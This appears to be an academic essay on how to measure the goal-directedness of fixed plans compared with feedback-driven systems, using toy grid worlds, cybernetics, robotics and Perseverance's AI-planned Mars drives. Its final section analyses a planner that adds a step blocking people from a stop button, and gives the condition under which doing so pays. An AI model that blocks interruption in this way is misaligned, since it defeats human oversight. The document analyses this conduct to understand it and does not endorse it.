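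MEG is also less able than the causal test to separate ends from means. In the model with hidden cheese, the mouse's choice affects the cheese only through the square it ends up in. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such cases a decision is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate variable as towards the final one. The plan "right" scores 0.69 for reaching the right-hand square whatever the odds of the cheese being there, but it scores 0 for the cheese when those odds are 50 per cent. In the causal test, we would change the odds before planning, and the planner would switch sides, showing that the square mattered only because of the cheese.

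### A cliff with an upward wind

MacDermott and colleagues tested the score in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The mover starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner, and a cliff runs along the top row between them. Each step gives a reward of −1, each step on a cliff square gives −10, and reaching the goal gives +10. With probability 0.3, wind carries the mover one square further up than intended.

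One experiment started from the best policy and replaced a growing share $\varepsilon$ of its actions with random ones. The score for the environment's own reward fell from 2.4 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ to 0.20 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and almost to 0 at $\varepsilon = 0.7$. The researchers also used a small neural network to search for the utility over squares that best predicted the behaviour. The score for that utility fell from 26.1 to 2.9 and then 0.10 at the same values of $\varepsilon$. These scores are sums over many moves, so they can be far higher than 0.69.

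The other experiment made the task easier by extending the goal to two, three or four squares and scored the best policy each time. The score for the true reward was 37.8 with one goal square, 21.4 with two, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. MacDermott and colleagues explain that doing well on an easy task is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. The score for the best-fitting utility stayed between 32.1 and 35.4. This was because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, and the network could find a utility that rewarded only those.

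The best policy scored 37.8, but the one that took one action in ten at random scored only 2.4. This is probably because the maximum entropy policies predict that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, whereas random actions are as common beside the cliff as anywhere else. A fixed list of commands followed in a wind makes the same kind of mistake, since it gives the next command however harmful that command is from the current square.

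The shortest list that avoids the cliff in calm air is one step down, nine to the right and one up. In the wind, the step down and the first eight steps to the right all have to be free of gusts, and the probability of that is

$$0.7^9\approx 0.04.$$

A gust on the ninth step to the right does no harm, because it lifts the mover straight to the goal. In the imitation library's *Learn a Reward Function using Maximum Conditional Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a programming tutorial that uses a narrower CliffWorld, the algorithm learned to assign the squares below the goal almost as high a reward as the goal itself, since the wind would eventually blow the mover up to the goal. Every run lasts exactly 40 steps, so landing on the cliff doesn't end it. If a gust lifts a mover with the short list onto the cliff, the mover will keep going right along the top row. It still reaches the goal,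 but it crosses six or seven of the eight cliff squares on average. A closed-loop policy would step down again after the first gust.

Some fixed lists still work in the wind. A planner that takes the wind into account can start the crossing from the bottom row and add a spare "down" after each step to the right. That list stays off the cliff more than nine times in ten, but loses one point for every extra move. The planner has allowed for gusts in general, but the executor presses "down" whether or not the wind blew on the previous step.

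### Interventions on the score

MacDermott and colleagues list the choice of variables as one limitation of MEG. If the target includes a system's own actions and the class of utilities is rich enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so any list of ten moves, each chosen from four options, scores 13.9 for the goal of making exactly those moves. A score can also be misleadingly low if the modeller did not measure what the system was aiming for.

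The score is also limited to the situations the system actually meets. On a calm day, a list of moves and a closed-loop policy that take the same route get the same score, even though a gust would make their routes diverge. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if their first moves take them into different parts of the world. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might separate true goals, which still predict behaviour when circumstances change, from spurious ones, which predict it only in the original circumstances, but they leave this to future work.

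In the table of scores for the mouse, the plan "right" and the mouse that follows the cheese both score 0.69 when the cheese is always on the right. If the chance of finding it there changes to 50 per cent after the plan is made, the plan's score falls to 0 and the mouse's stays at 0.69, so the cheese was a spurious goal for the executor. Suppose instead that the chance changes to 20 per cent before the plan is made, and the modeller treats the cheese as visible. A planner that knows of the change writes "left" and one that doesn't writes "right", but both plans score 0.19. Only the signed version of the score distinguishes them, giving 0.19 for "left" and −0.19 for "right".

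An observer who can't intervene has much less evidence. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume the observer knows how an AI system behaves in one environment and what its decisions lead to there. They also assume the system predicts those effects correctly and always chooses what it expects to be best. In their example, the system picks one of two treatments for patients, and doctors then start giving all the patients another drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two models of the disease fit the old records equally well. In one, the first treatment now works for 20 per cent of patients and the second for 80 per cent. In the other, the first works for 80 per cent and the second for 40 per cent. The observer doesn't know which model the system has learned, so they can't predict which treatment it will choose next.

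That result concerns a planner that is told about the new drug and replans. A recording of an executor provides little information about such a planner. Bellot and colleagues need data in which every decision occurs at least sometimes, and running a plan that always specifies "right" produces no data on what would have followed from "left".

### Language models that plan and then build

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that MEG and similar scores mix goal-directedness with ability. They want to know how fully a model uses the abilities it has, and define

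$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{best}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]},$$

where $R$ is the total reward and "best" refers to the best policy available to a system with the same abilities.

The score for the plan "right" depends on which abilities we assume a mover has, which is the earlier modelling choice in another form. This calculation, too, applies the definition to a new case. Suppose the cheese is on the right 80 per cent of the time and earns a reward of 1, so that random moves earn 0.5 on average. A mover that can't see can earn at most 0.8, so the plan scores $0.3/0.3 = 1$. A mover that can see could earn 1, so the plan scores $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$. Failure counts against the system here. If the cheese is on the right only 20 per cent of the time, the plan earns less than random moves do, and the scores are −1 and −0.6.

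In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks with toy blocks. In "Plan and Execute", a model had to choose how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height and then build them. The environment replaced 20 per cent of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted a passage from Wikipedia as a distraction. A fixed list of ten actions would run without a replacement only about 11 per cent of the time ($0.8^{10}$), but the models received an update after every action and could correct for replacements. None did the task perfectly. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very high for goal-directedness, because they built about as well within the larger task as they did when building was the whole task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they built almost perfectly when given only the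 building task but did no better than the others at the full task.

The models did worst at gathering information before building. They had to estimate the blocks' heights from noisy measurements, and all of them took fewer measurements when this was only the first part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without taking them. Measuring too little does more harm when the plan is fixed, because nothing learned while building can correct the resulting errors.

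In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a plan in a model's internal activations. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, move through grids one action at a time, and trained a second network to predict its next ten actions from those activations. Before the model began reasoning, the best version of this network got the first action right 41.5 per cent of the time and the first five all right 7.3 per cent of the time, against 0.1 per cent for guessing. After reasoning, it got the first action right 66.5 per cent of the time but did worse than before on sequences of five or more. The model therefore held some information about its route before its first step, though much less than a written list would, and reasoning shifted that information towards the next move.

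Arghal and colleagues also reconstructed the model's internal map of the grid. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on that map. This case is like the outdated forecast, except that the planner's information was recovered from its activations instead of assumed by the modeller. The evidence is still partly correlational. When they altered the activations, the model's choices changed only if they altered all layers at once and at particular positions in the text.

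Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical of reading goals from a system's internals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that classifiers given the raw weights did no better than chance at identifying which task a network had learned. They argue that many different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. Their classifiers used fixed weights, while Arghal and colleagues used activations during a particular task, so the two results are compatible. A printed list of moves has neither weights nor activations, so anyone looking for a goal this way has to examine the planner.

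## A striking snake, a homing torpedo and a tilting tray: feedback as the mark of purpose

The causal-graph test, which does not require feedback during execution, can count a mouse that moves blindly as an agent. An older tradition, which began with wartime work on anti-aircraft fire, treats feedback as central to purpose. During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would use tracking data to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The shell could not use feedback in flight because it could not change course after leaving the gun, so any correction had to be made before firing. As Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as *negative feedback*, in which a system acts to reduce the gap between its present state and a goal.

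### Purposeful and teleological behaviour

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) examine an object's inputs and outputs, not its internal organisation. They call any change of an object relative to its surroundings "behaviour". Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy, which a thrown object does not. Active behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a goal, a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A clock's behaviour is active and orderly but not purposeful, because its movement doesn't lead to any specific final condition.

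They then divide purposeful behaviour by whether signals from the goal keep guiding it after it starts. A target-seeking torpedo steers by such signals throughout its run. A snake striking at a frog probably can't, because the strike ends before a nerve impulse could travel from the retina to the brain and on to the muscles. Both behave purposefully, but they call only the torpedo's behaviour "teleological".

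Rosenblueth and colleagues restrict the word "teleology" because it had been discredited by people taking it to imply a cause that comes later than its effect. Control by error does not imply this, since the torpedo's rudder responds to its present distance from its course. The restriction also makes the term more precise than "purposeful", which they admit is vague. They add that continuous feedback works better when the goal moves, though it can also fail badly. A patient with a damaged cerebellum who lifts a glass of water overshoots in wider and wider swings until the water spills. If the hand is 4 cm to the left of its path and each correction is two and a half times the error, it goes 6 cm to the right, then 9 cm to the left. A fixed plan never overcorrects in this way because it does not respond to error.

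The warehouse cart resembles another of their examples, a machine set to hit a luminous object although it can't detect light. They classify that machine as purposeful without feedback. But they deny that a gun is purposeful in itself, because reaching a goal isn't intrinsic to how it works and it can just as well be fired at random. The cart can be loaded with a random list too. They don't explain how the machine set to hit the light differs from an aimed gun.

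"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" holds that all purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal "at some time". The snake receives them before it strikes. In the cart's case, the planning program received them before it made the plan. Unlike the program and the cart, the snake's eyes and muscles belong to one animal, which can look again if it misses.

The classification also depends on when the behaviour begins and ends. Their feedback branch includes throwing a stone at a moving target and shooting with a bow as examples of behaviour that relies on prediction, although nothing corrects the stone or the arrow in flight. This makes sense if the behaviour includes the time the archer spends following the target. If it covers only the flight, the arrow is in the same position as the cart.

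### Taylor's objections

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) attacks nearly every term in the scheme. He points out that a motionless object surrounded by moving ones would count as behaving, because its relation to its surroundings changes. He also notes that "correlation" is undefined, and takes it to mean some mutual relation between two things. In that sense, a cart that has run into a pallet has reached a definite correlation in space with the pallet, and nothing in the definition makes the shelf its goal rather than the pallet. Taylor raises this difficulty for inanimate things in general, and doubts that anyone could pick out their goals without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

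In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied to Taylor with the example of a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls, rather than a person, were driving it. They also complained that Taylor objected to almost everything in their paper but offered no account of purpose himself. Taylor accepted the complaint and proposed that purposeful behaviour depends on a desire and a belief, either of which may be unconscious.

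The car example is a good answer for machines with feedback. If the man dodges left and the car turns left, an observer can tell from its corrections that he is the goal, without knowing who built the car. A cart that follows a list makes no corrections, so an observer can't tell from its movement whether the goal is the shelf or the pallet. Identifying the shelf as the goal requires looking at the program or the person who ran it, as Taylor predicted.

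### Disturbing a system on its way to a target

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an *optimizing system* by how it responds to disturbances rather than by the signals it uses. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, even when something disturbs it on the way. One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the next steps bring it back. A ball in a valley also qualifies, because it ends up at the bottom even after a push. A satellite doesn't, because a push puts it into a different orbit and it has no tendency to return.

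On an open floor, the cart with the list behaves like the satellite. If someone shoves it half a metre sideways, it puts the box down half a metre from the right place. If a knock turns it by ten degrees before it sets off, its route of six metres forward and four to the left turns by the same angle, and the box ends up about 1.26 metres from the right place. No later line in the list reduces either error.

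A planner can also fail this test. Suppose the warehouse program examines each route once and keeps the shortest so far in memory. If someone overwrites that entry with a longer route after the program has passed the best one, the program writes a list for a route that is longer than necessary. It searches in pursuit of a goal, but unlike the square-root program, it doesn't recover from the disturbance. Flint is not defining agency, though, and counts a growing tree as an optimizing system but not as a goal-directed agent.

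Flint also declines to say which part of such a system does the optimizing. A person needs a liver to earn money, but it makes no sense to ask whether the liver is optimizing for money. Flint thinks we can identify the part that optimizes only in systems that divide fairly cleanly into an engine and an object, such as a robot moving a vase. For a fixed plan, this matters most when the surroundings help produce the result.

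### Tilting a tray without looking

In *An Exploration of Sensorless Manipulation* (1988), Erdmann and Mason drop a flat object into a tray at a random angle. A robot arm then tilts the tray, and the object slides into and along the walls and into corners. Some tilts reduce the number of possible orientations, and for some objects a series of tilts leaves only one. Erdmann and Mason wrote a planner that finds such a series using a simple model of sliding, and they report that "sometimes the programs work". They describe the method as using "mechanical decisions in place of environmental inquiries".

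LaValle's *Gaining Information Without Sensors* gives a simpler version, with a ball in a tray that has barriers glued to it. Six tilts bring the ball to the goal from any starting position, and the planner finds them by tracking every place the ball could be.

For example, suppose a cart is in a corridor of five squares, numbered from 1 at the left end, and its list consists only of "left". Each move takes the cart from square $x$ to $\max(1, x-1)$, because the wall stops it at square 1. The last column of the table gives the entropy of the cart's position, in bits, when the cart is equally likely to start in any square.

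| Moves left so far | Squares where the cart could be | Uncertainty in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2.32 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.92 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |

Four moves are therefore enough from anywhere. With six, the cart still finishes in square 1 if it is pushed two squares to the right once, as long as the push comes before the fifth move. A push just after the fourth move takes the cart from square 1 to square 3, and the last two moves bring it back. If the push comes after the fifth move, the cart finishes in square 2.

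The list of moves is the same for every starting square, so the correction must come from the wall. In an endless corridor, the same moves would shift all five possible positions equally far left, and the uncertainty would stay at 2.32 bits.

The planner can choose other targets too. The plan "left" four times and then "right" twice brings the cart to square 3 from any start. But no wall corrects the cart's position during the last two moves, so if someone pushes it one square to the right after the fourth move, it finishes in square 4.

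### What the planner adds to the walls

A planner may not be necessary if the walls do the correcting. Mannam, Volkov, Mason and colleagues (2018) tested this with random tilts in *Sensorless Pose Determination using Randomized Action Sequences*. They simulated an L-shaped Allen key in a tray and ran 43 random sequences of 50 tilts, each from 10,000 starting poses. For each of 29 sequences, all 10,000 runs ended in the same cell of a grid of 64 positions and orientations. The fastest sequence took eight tilts, while Erdmann and Mason's plan took five.

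So an outcome that resists disturbance is not, on its own, evidence that anyone planned it. A random sequence can converge on a pose that nobody picked, while a planner can pick the pose and look for a short way to reach it. Choosing among sequences can have some of the same effect as planning. When Mannam and colleagues tried their fastest sequence on 15 triangular objects, it converged for 10, and they suspected that by choosing the best of 43 they had in effect made a plan for the Allen key. Convergence also depends on the surroundings. The sequence still converged on 10 of 13 floors where friction varied slightly from place to place, but on none of the seven where it varied more.

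The correcting surface can also belong to the executor. In *Caging in Time*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2024) had a robot push objects around a table without any sensing. A moving ring of bars would keep an object inside it. The robot has only one bar, but it moves the bar to each side of the object in turn, before the object can leave the region the ring would have enclosed. When the researchers swapped the object for one of a different shape partway through, the new object still followed the path. The robot's own moves keep the object within the region, although the robot would make the same moves on an empty table. Wang and colleagues allow for uncertainty about the object, but mostly not for errors in the robot's own movements.

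### Whether plan and corridor together have a goal

By Flint's definition, the six-move list, the cart and the corridor together form an optimizing system with a small basin. The definition of 1943 gives a less definite answer. Let $e$ be the cart's distance from the left end. With the list, each move changes it according to

$$e_{k+1}=\max(0,\,e_k-1).$$

A cart with a sensor and the rule "move left unless you are at the left end" follows the same equation. Rosenblueth and colleagues do not consider an object's internal organisation, and they count any outside event that modifies the object as input, which would include contact with a wall. If the output is the cart's position, they have no grounds for calling one cart teleological and the other not. The carts do differ if the output is the command to the motors, because the one with the list keeps commanding "left" after it reaches the wall.

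Moving the goal separates the two kinds of control more clearly than pushing the cart does. Suppose a painted mark shows where the cart should stop, and someone repaints it in square 3 after the plan is made. A cart that steers by the mark stops in square 3, while the cart that follows the list still goes to the wall. The walls correct errors in position relative to one fixed place, but they can't correct a plan that heads for the wrong place. It is therefore reasonable to call the plan and corridor together goal-directed in the sense that a ball in a valley is, but this doesn't justify expecting them to follow the mark.

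In a review posted under Flint's essay, the reviewer goes further and defines agency as optimization plus learning, because an agent can steer a class of worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. A plan of six moves to the left does work in a small class of worlds, namely every corridor of up to seven squares with the target at the left end. But the planner fixed that class beforehand, and the cart never learns which corridor it is in.

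### Plasticity

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, measure directly what the list lacks. *Plasticity* is the influence of a system's observations on its actions. They start with any rule $\lambda$ that gives action probabilities for each history of observations and actions, and a set $\mathcal{E}$ of environments. The plasticity of $\lambda$ from the observations in steps $a$ to $b$ to the actions in steps $c$ to $d$ is

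$$\mathfrak{P}(\lambda,\mathcal{E})=\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\ \sum_{i=\max(a,c)}^{d}\mathbb{I}\big(O_{a:\min(b,i)};\,A_i \mid O_{1:a-1},A_{1:i-1}\big).$$

Each term measures how much the chosen observations reduce uncertainty about action $A_i$, given the earlier observations and all previous actions. Abel and colleagues show that these terms are zero in every environment for open-loop systems and for systems whose actions depend only on their own past actions or on the number of steps elapsed.

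The six-move list therefore scores zero, with or without walls. The cart with the sensor starts in one of five equally likely squares and moves left zero to four times before it stops. Its observations determine which of these five sequences it produces, so in this corridor it scores $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits, the same amount of uncertainty that the walls remove for the cart with the list. Plasticity distinguishes the two carts even though they take identical paths.

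*Artificial Agency Program* (2026) points out that a high score may reflect mere reactivity rather than learning, and recommends reporting it with a measure of how much the system's parameters change. A thermostat in a room with unpredictable weather, for example, scores above zero although its rule never changes.

Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some *empowerment*, which is the influence of its actions on its later observations. Empowerment can describe everything a body could do or one particular way of behaving. The cart's body has some empowerment because different lists would take it to different squares, but the list alone has none because a sequence that could not have been different carries no information. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) similarly argues that a system with only one available action can move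 but cannot steer.

But the narrower reading rules out too much. Any deterministic rule, taken alone, has zero empowerment because its past observations fix its next action. That would disqualify the thermostat and the cart with the sensor too. On the broader reading, both carts have empowerment, and only plasticity separates them. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) notes that the original definition of empowerment assumed open-loop action, since it measured how much a system could affect the world with sequences of actions chosen in advance.

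Determinism in the environment causes a similar problem. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that every system has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment, since nothing there could have turned out otherwise. Suppose the warehouse program writes a different list for each of eight shelf numbers. If we treat the eight jobs as eight deterministic environments, the program scores zero relative to the whole set, because the score for a set is the highest score in any single environment. The score therefore doesn't reflect that the program would have written a different list for a different shelf.

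If a single environment draws the shelf number at random, the separate windows for observations and actions become useful. The program and cart, treated as one system, have a plasticity of $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits from observations made before planning to actions during the drive, and zero from observations made during the drive to those same actions. The 3-bit figure assumes that writing the list is an internal step. If writing the list is instead one of the system's actions, anyone who knows the earlier actions can predict the whole drive, so the 3 bits are attributed to the writing rather than to the drive.

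## A Mars rover drive planned by a language model: adaptation at several timescales

The warehouse cart gets all its information before it moves. Real equipment often follows a plan but also senses something on the way, as NASA's Perseverance rover did on two drives on Mars. On 8 and 10 December 2025, it drove 210 and 246 metres along routes that a language model had planned. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover, describes these as the first drives on another world planned by artificial intelligence (*NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, 2026).

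The two drives make up about 1 per cent of the 45.22 km that the rover had covered by 11 October 2026. *NASA's Perseverance Just Broke The Off-World Driving Record, While Mostly Steering Itself* (Farkas, 2026) reports that the rover steered itself for more than 90 per cent of that distance, between points that people on Earth had set. In the December drives, the model set those points instead.

### The part fixed on Earth

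These points are *waypoints*, fixed locations where the rover starts a new set of instructions. Human planners usually place them no more than 100 metres apart. For the December drives, JPL gave the task to Claude, a model from Anthropic. Claude's inputs included high-resolution images taken from Mars orbit and data on the slope of the ground. Claude identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints.

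Claude and the ground team planned the drive together. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, Claude assembled the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its draft, and wrote the commands in the rover's markup language. Engineers then ran the commands through a simulation with more than 500,000 variables to check the rover's predicted positions and look for hazards, and made only minor changes. Ground-level images that Claude had not seen showed the sand ripples on either side of one narrow corridor more clearly, so the rover's drivers divided the route more precisely there.

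Once the commands had gone out, nobody on Earth could correct the drive. A signal took about 20 minutes each way. The second drive lasted two and a half hours at an average of 2.7 cm per second, so the rover would have travelled about 66 metres between taking a picture and receiving even an instant reply.

### The part adjusted on Mars

Between waypoints, the rover's navigation software, AutoNav, builds a height map from pairs of camera images and picks a path that avoids rocks and steep slopes. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* animates the drive of 10 December and shows the alternative paths the software was comparing from moment to moment. The plan therefore did not fully determine the steering on that drive.

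AutoNav is itself a planner, but its plans are very short. The rover takes new images each time the software plans a path, about once per metre (Chiu, Wilson and colleagues, 2026, *Learning to Drive on Mars*). At the average speed of the second drive, a metre takes 37 seconds. If a stone rolled in front of a wheel just after the cameras took a pair of images, AutoNav would have no picture of it until the next pair.

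The software is also limited to scanning for hazards up to about 15 metres ahead, as Futurism's *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously* reports, so it can't check at the start of a 246-metre drive whether the last waypoint is still a good place to go. It assesses the ground only by its shape. Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues (2023) write in *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* that human planners must therefore mark possible sand traps and other hazards that shape doesn't reveal as "keep-out zones" before a drive.

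### Changing the terrain at three moments

Chiu and colleagues treat the Martian terrain as static, so the following changes are thought experiments. But planners face an equivalent situation whenever the terrain has a feature that their images don't show.

Changing the terrain shows which parts respond to it, but not which variables are decisions. A decision rule has to respond to an outcome for its own sake, and the terrain matters to a planner only as a means, like the ice in the mouse example. So suppose that each time the terrain changes, the scientists also move the destination 50 metres north.

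If the destination changes and a new boulder field appears before planning, and the field is visible in orbital images, Claude plans a route around it to the new destination. The waypoints are then a decision, provided that Claude's choice would no longer depend on the destination if it were told that the rover couldn't move. The ground team can also respond by editing the route. AutoNav's search procedure stays the same, and the new destination affects its steering only through the waypoints.

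Claude may get no information about smaller features. Rankin and colleagues say the orbital maps usually have a resolution of 30 to 60 cm per pixel, so a 35 cm rock that AutoNav steered around in July 2023 would be about one pixel wide at best. Such a rock is like the pallet missing from the warehouse map, however long it has lain there. The sand ripples in the corridor were an intermediate case, because the ground team knew about them in time to change the route but Claude did not.

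After the commands have been sent, a new rock between two waypoints makes AutoNav steer differently, but the waypoints don't change. New sand is more dangerous because AutoNav doesn't recognise it as a hazard in advance. The rover can still measure how much its wheels slip by comparing successive images, and can correct its estimate of its position. If the destination changes, nothing on board responds, so the rover drives to the old one.

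At this stage, only the path between waypoints could still be a decision, and its utility would be reaching the next waypoint safely, not reaching the place the scientists now prefer. As with the warehouse program, whether the path is a decision depends on what counts as the rule. If the rule is the whole search procedure, it never changes, and the path is a chance variable. If each newly selected path counts as a new rule, the path can be a decision, but only if the software would no longer adjust the path to reach the waypoint when the wheels had no grip.

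A drive in 2022 shows the limits of local steering. The ground team had written one plan for three *sols*, or Martian days, and the route passed between two craters, each surrounded by a keep-out zone. NASA's *First Multiple-Sol Drive* explains that the rover's position estimate gets less certain as it drives, and that the software enlarges every keep-out zone by the amount of the uncertainty. A corridor of width $w$ between two zones therefore shrinks to $w-2u$ when the uncertainty is $u$. For example, a 40-metre corridor is 10 metres wide at an uncertainty of 15 metres, and closes at 20. After about 470 metres, AutoNav could find no path that was sure to avoid both zones, and the rover stopped, 14 metres into the third sol's drive. The ground team had expected this. AutoNav could search for a path to the waypoint but could not change the waypoints.

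The ground team adapted by planning another drive after it received new images, and the rover covered 245 metres on the following sol. NASA notes that the team locates the rover precisely each time it sends new instructions, which resets the uncertainty about its position to zero and widens the corridors again.

The same applies if the terrain and the destination change on 9 December, between the two AI-planned drives. The ground team can see the new terrain if it appears in the rover's latest images. Claude can take account of it only if someone supplies those images or the spacecraft photographs the area again. If Claude writes the second route, or people revise it, after the news arrives, the route responds to the changes and its waypoints are a decision. If both routes were already final on 8 December, the second is as fixed as the first, even though it is driven two days later.

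### Measuring the speed of adaptation

Someone who feels cold can put on a coat within a minute, but a species needs many generations to evolve thicker fur. MacDermott and colleagues use this contrast to argue that adaptation comes in degrees, and suggest measuring how quickly and how effectively a system responds to different interventions. For Perseverance, the speed depends on what changes:

| What can respond | Typical wait | Changes it responds to | Changes it misses |
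|---|---|---|---|
| AutoNav | Under a minute | Rocks and slopes near the rover | Unmarked sand, a new destination |
| Onboard scheduler | During the same sol | Activities that run short or long | A badly placed waypoint |
| Ground team and Claude | One to three sols | New images, a new destination | Anything they haven't yet heard of |
| Software developers | Months or years | Patterns across many drives | Problems during a single drive |

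The onboard scheduler is a separate program. Until October 2023, the rover carried out its activities at times the ground team had set in advance. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) describes how the new software adjusts the schedule during execution according to how long activities actually take, which has cut the rover's idle time significantly. So a plan's timing can be closed-loop even when its route is open-loop.

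The slowest row can speed up the others. Chiu and colleagues collected records from about 500 sols of driving and measured slip as

$$S=\frac{\lVert p_{\text{wheels}}-p_{\text{images}}\rVert}{d_{\text{wheels}}},$$

where $p_{\text{wheels}}$ is the rover's position according to the turning of its wheels, $p_{\text{images}}$ is its position according to its cameras, and $d_{\text{wheels}}$ is the distance the wheels should have covered. If the wheels turn far enough for 10 metres and the images show 7 metres in the same direction, the slip is 0.3. They trained a model to predict slip from the appearance of the ground, and added its predictions to the map that AutoNav searches on a test rover on Earth. The search procedure stayed as it was. With such a map, a rover on Mars might steer around new sand within a minute instead of waiting for people to mark it.

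To measure effectiveness, MacDermott and colleagues propose comparing a system's performance with and without an intervention. A 2023 drive through a boulder field allows a rough comparison. Nobody can drive the same field with the rocks removed, so the straight-line route has to serve as the baseline. According to JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* (2023), that route was 520 metres long, including two stops for science, and the rover drove 759 metres to get through the field. Much of the extra 46 per cent came from AutoNav adapting the route to avoid rocks that the orbital images didn't show.

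AutoNav responds far sooner than the ground team, but it cannot respond to a new destination by itself, however much time it has. A single score for speed would hide this difference, which is the most important one in the table. MacDermott and colleagues list the ability to adapt to new goals separately, as *retargetability*, and measure it by the changes in utility that a system adapts to. For someone who has to stop or redirect a machine, retargetability may matter more than how fast the machine avoids rocks.

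### Repeated planning

The icy mouse can show what a later planning session is worth. Suppose it writes a slip that says "right", someone then reverses the odds for good, and the planner hears of this immediately. Each run on the old slip finds the cheese with probability 0.30 instead of 0.70. If the mouse writes a new slip before every run, it loses at most 0.4 pieces of cheese on average before it catches up. If each slip covers ten runs, it can lose

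$$10\times(0.70-0.30)=4$$

pieces. If it never writes another slip, it loses 0.4 on every run for as long as the runs continue. This shortfall from the best possible result is the *regret*, which MacDermott and colleagues mention as one common measure of performance.

Frequent planning helps only if the planners receive new data in time. During three sols in 2022, the ground team had to write each day's plan before data from the previous drive had come down. As Rankin and colleagues explain, the planners sent the old commands again with extra waypoints at the end, and the rover stored the number of its current leg so that it would skip the legs it had finished. It drove 699.9 metres without the planners ever knowing exactly where the previous drive had ended. Anthropic reports that the engineers estimate Claude will halve the time it takes to plan a route, but faster planning would not have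 made the missing data arrive any sooner.

Better sensing on the rover can even slow the cycle. Perseverance can now determine its exact position by matching its own images to orbital ones, and JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* states that operators can therefore command drives of potentially unlimited length without the rover contacting Earth. This removes the uncertainty that closed the corridor in 2022. But one set of waypoints can then stay in force for much longer, and the scientists may change their minds in the meantime.

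People in the cycle decide which images Claude receives, check its route, and judge after each drive whether the rover is fit to continue. If they gave Claude the same inputs before every session, its routes would not respond to anything that had happened on Mars, however often it planned. Evidence that the whole operation adapts from drive to drive is therefore not evidence that the language model adapts.

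The phrase "only at planning time" is accurate for the waypoints that Perseverance received for 8 December. They could have been different if Claude or the ground team had known something else beforehand, but nothing that happened during the drive could alter them. The phrase is misleading for a series of drives, because each planning session can use what earlier drives revealed. A mistake then lasts only until the next informed session, so it makes sense to treat the old and new terrain as one variable, as Kenton and colleagues do with the rewards in their bandit problem. The rover, the ground team and Claude together adapt to any change that the planners hear about and that lasts long enough for the next plan to take it into account.

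## A plan that blocks its own interruption: what a plan inherits from its planner

When the scientists changed their minds about the destination, nothing on board the rover could respond. An executor with that limitation can still block an attempt to stop it, because the planner may have foreseen the attempt and added a step to prevent it. The fact that the executor is not an agent may therefore reassure people who want to stop it more than it should.

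Suppose the warehouse cart has a stop button, and people press it on 20 per cent of runs. On all other runs, the cart delivers the box. The cart can also lower a roller shutter behind it as it enters the aisle. This keeps people away from the button, but on 5 per cent of runs the shutter catches the load and spoils the delivery. The plain list of moves succeeds with probability 0.80, and the list with the shutter with probability 0.95. A planner that maximises the probability of delivery therefore adds the line "lower the shutter".

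In general, if people would stop the cart with probability $s$ and the shutter spoils the delivery with probability $f$, the line is worth adding whenever $s > f$. The planner needs no goal besides delivery, not even a goal of staying in control. During the drive, the motor controller lowers the shutter only because that is the next line of the plan.

### Foreseen and unforeseen interruptions

News that arrives before planning can add the shutter line or remove it. News that arrives later can't do either.

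| Stops the planner expects | Attempts to stop the cart during the drive | Shutter line in the list? | Probability of delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of runs | 20% of runs | Yes | 0.95 |
| 20% of runs | None | Yes | 0.95 |
| 1% of runs | 1% of runs | No | 0.99 |
| 1% of runs | 50% of runs | No | 0.50 |

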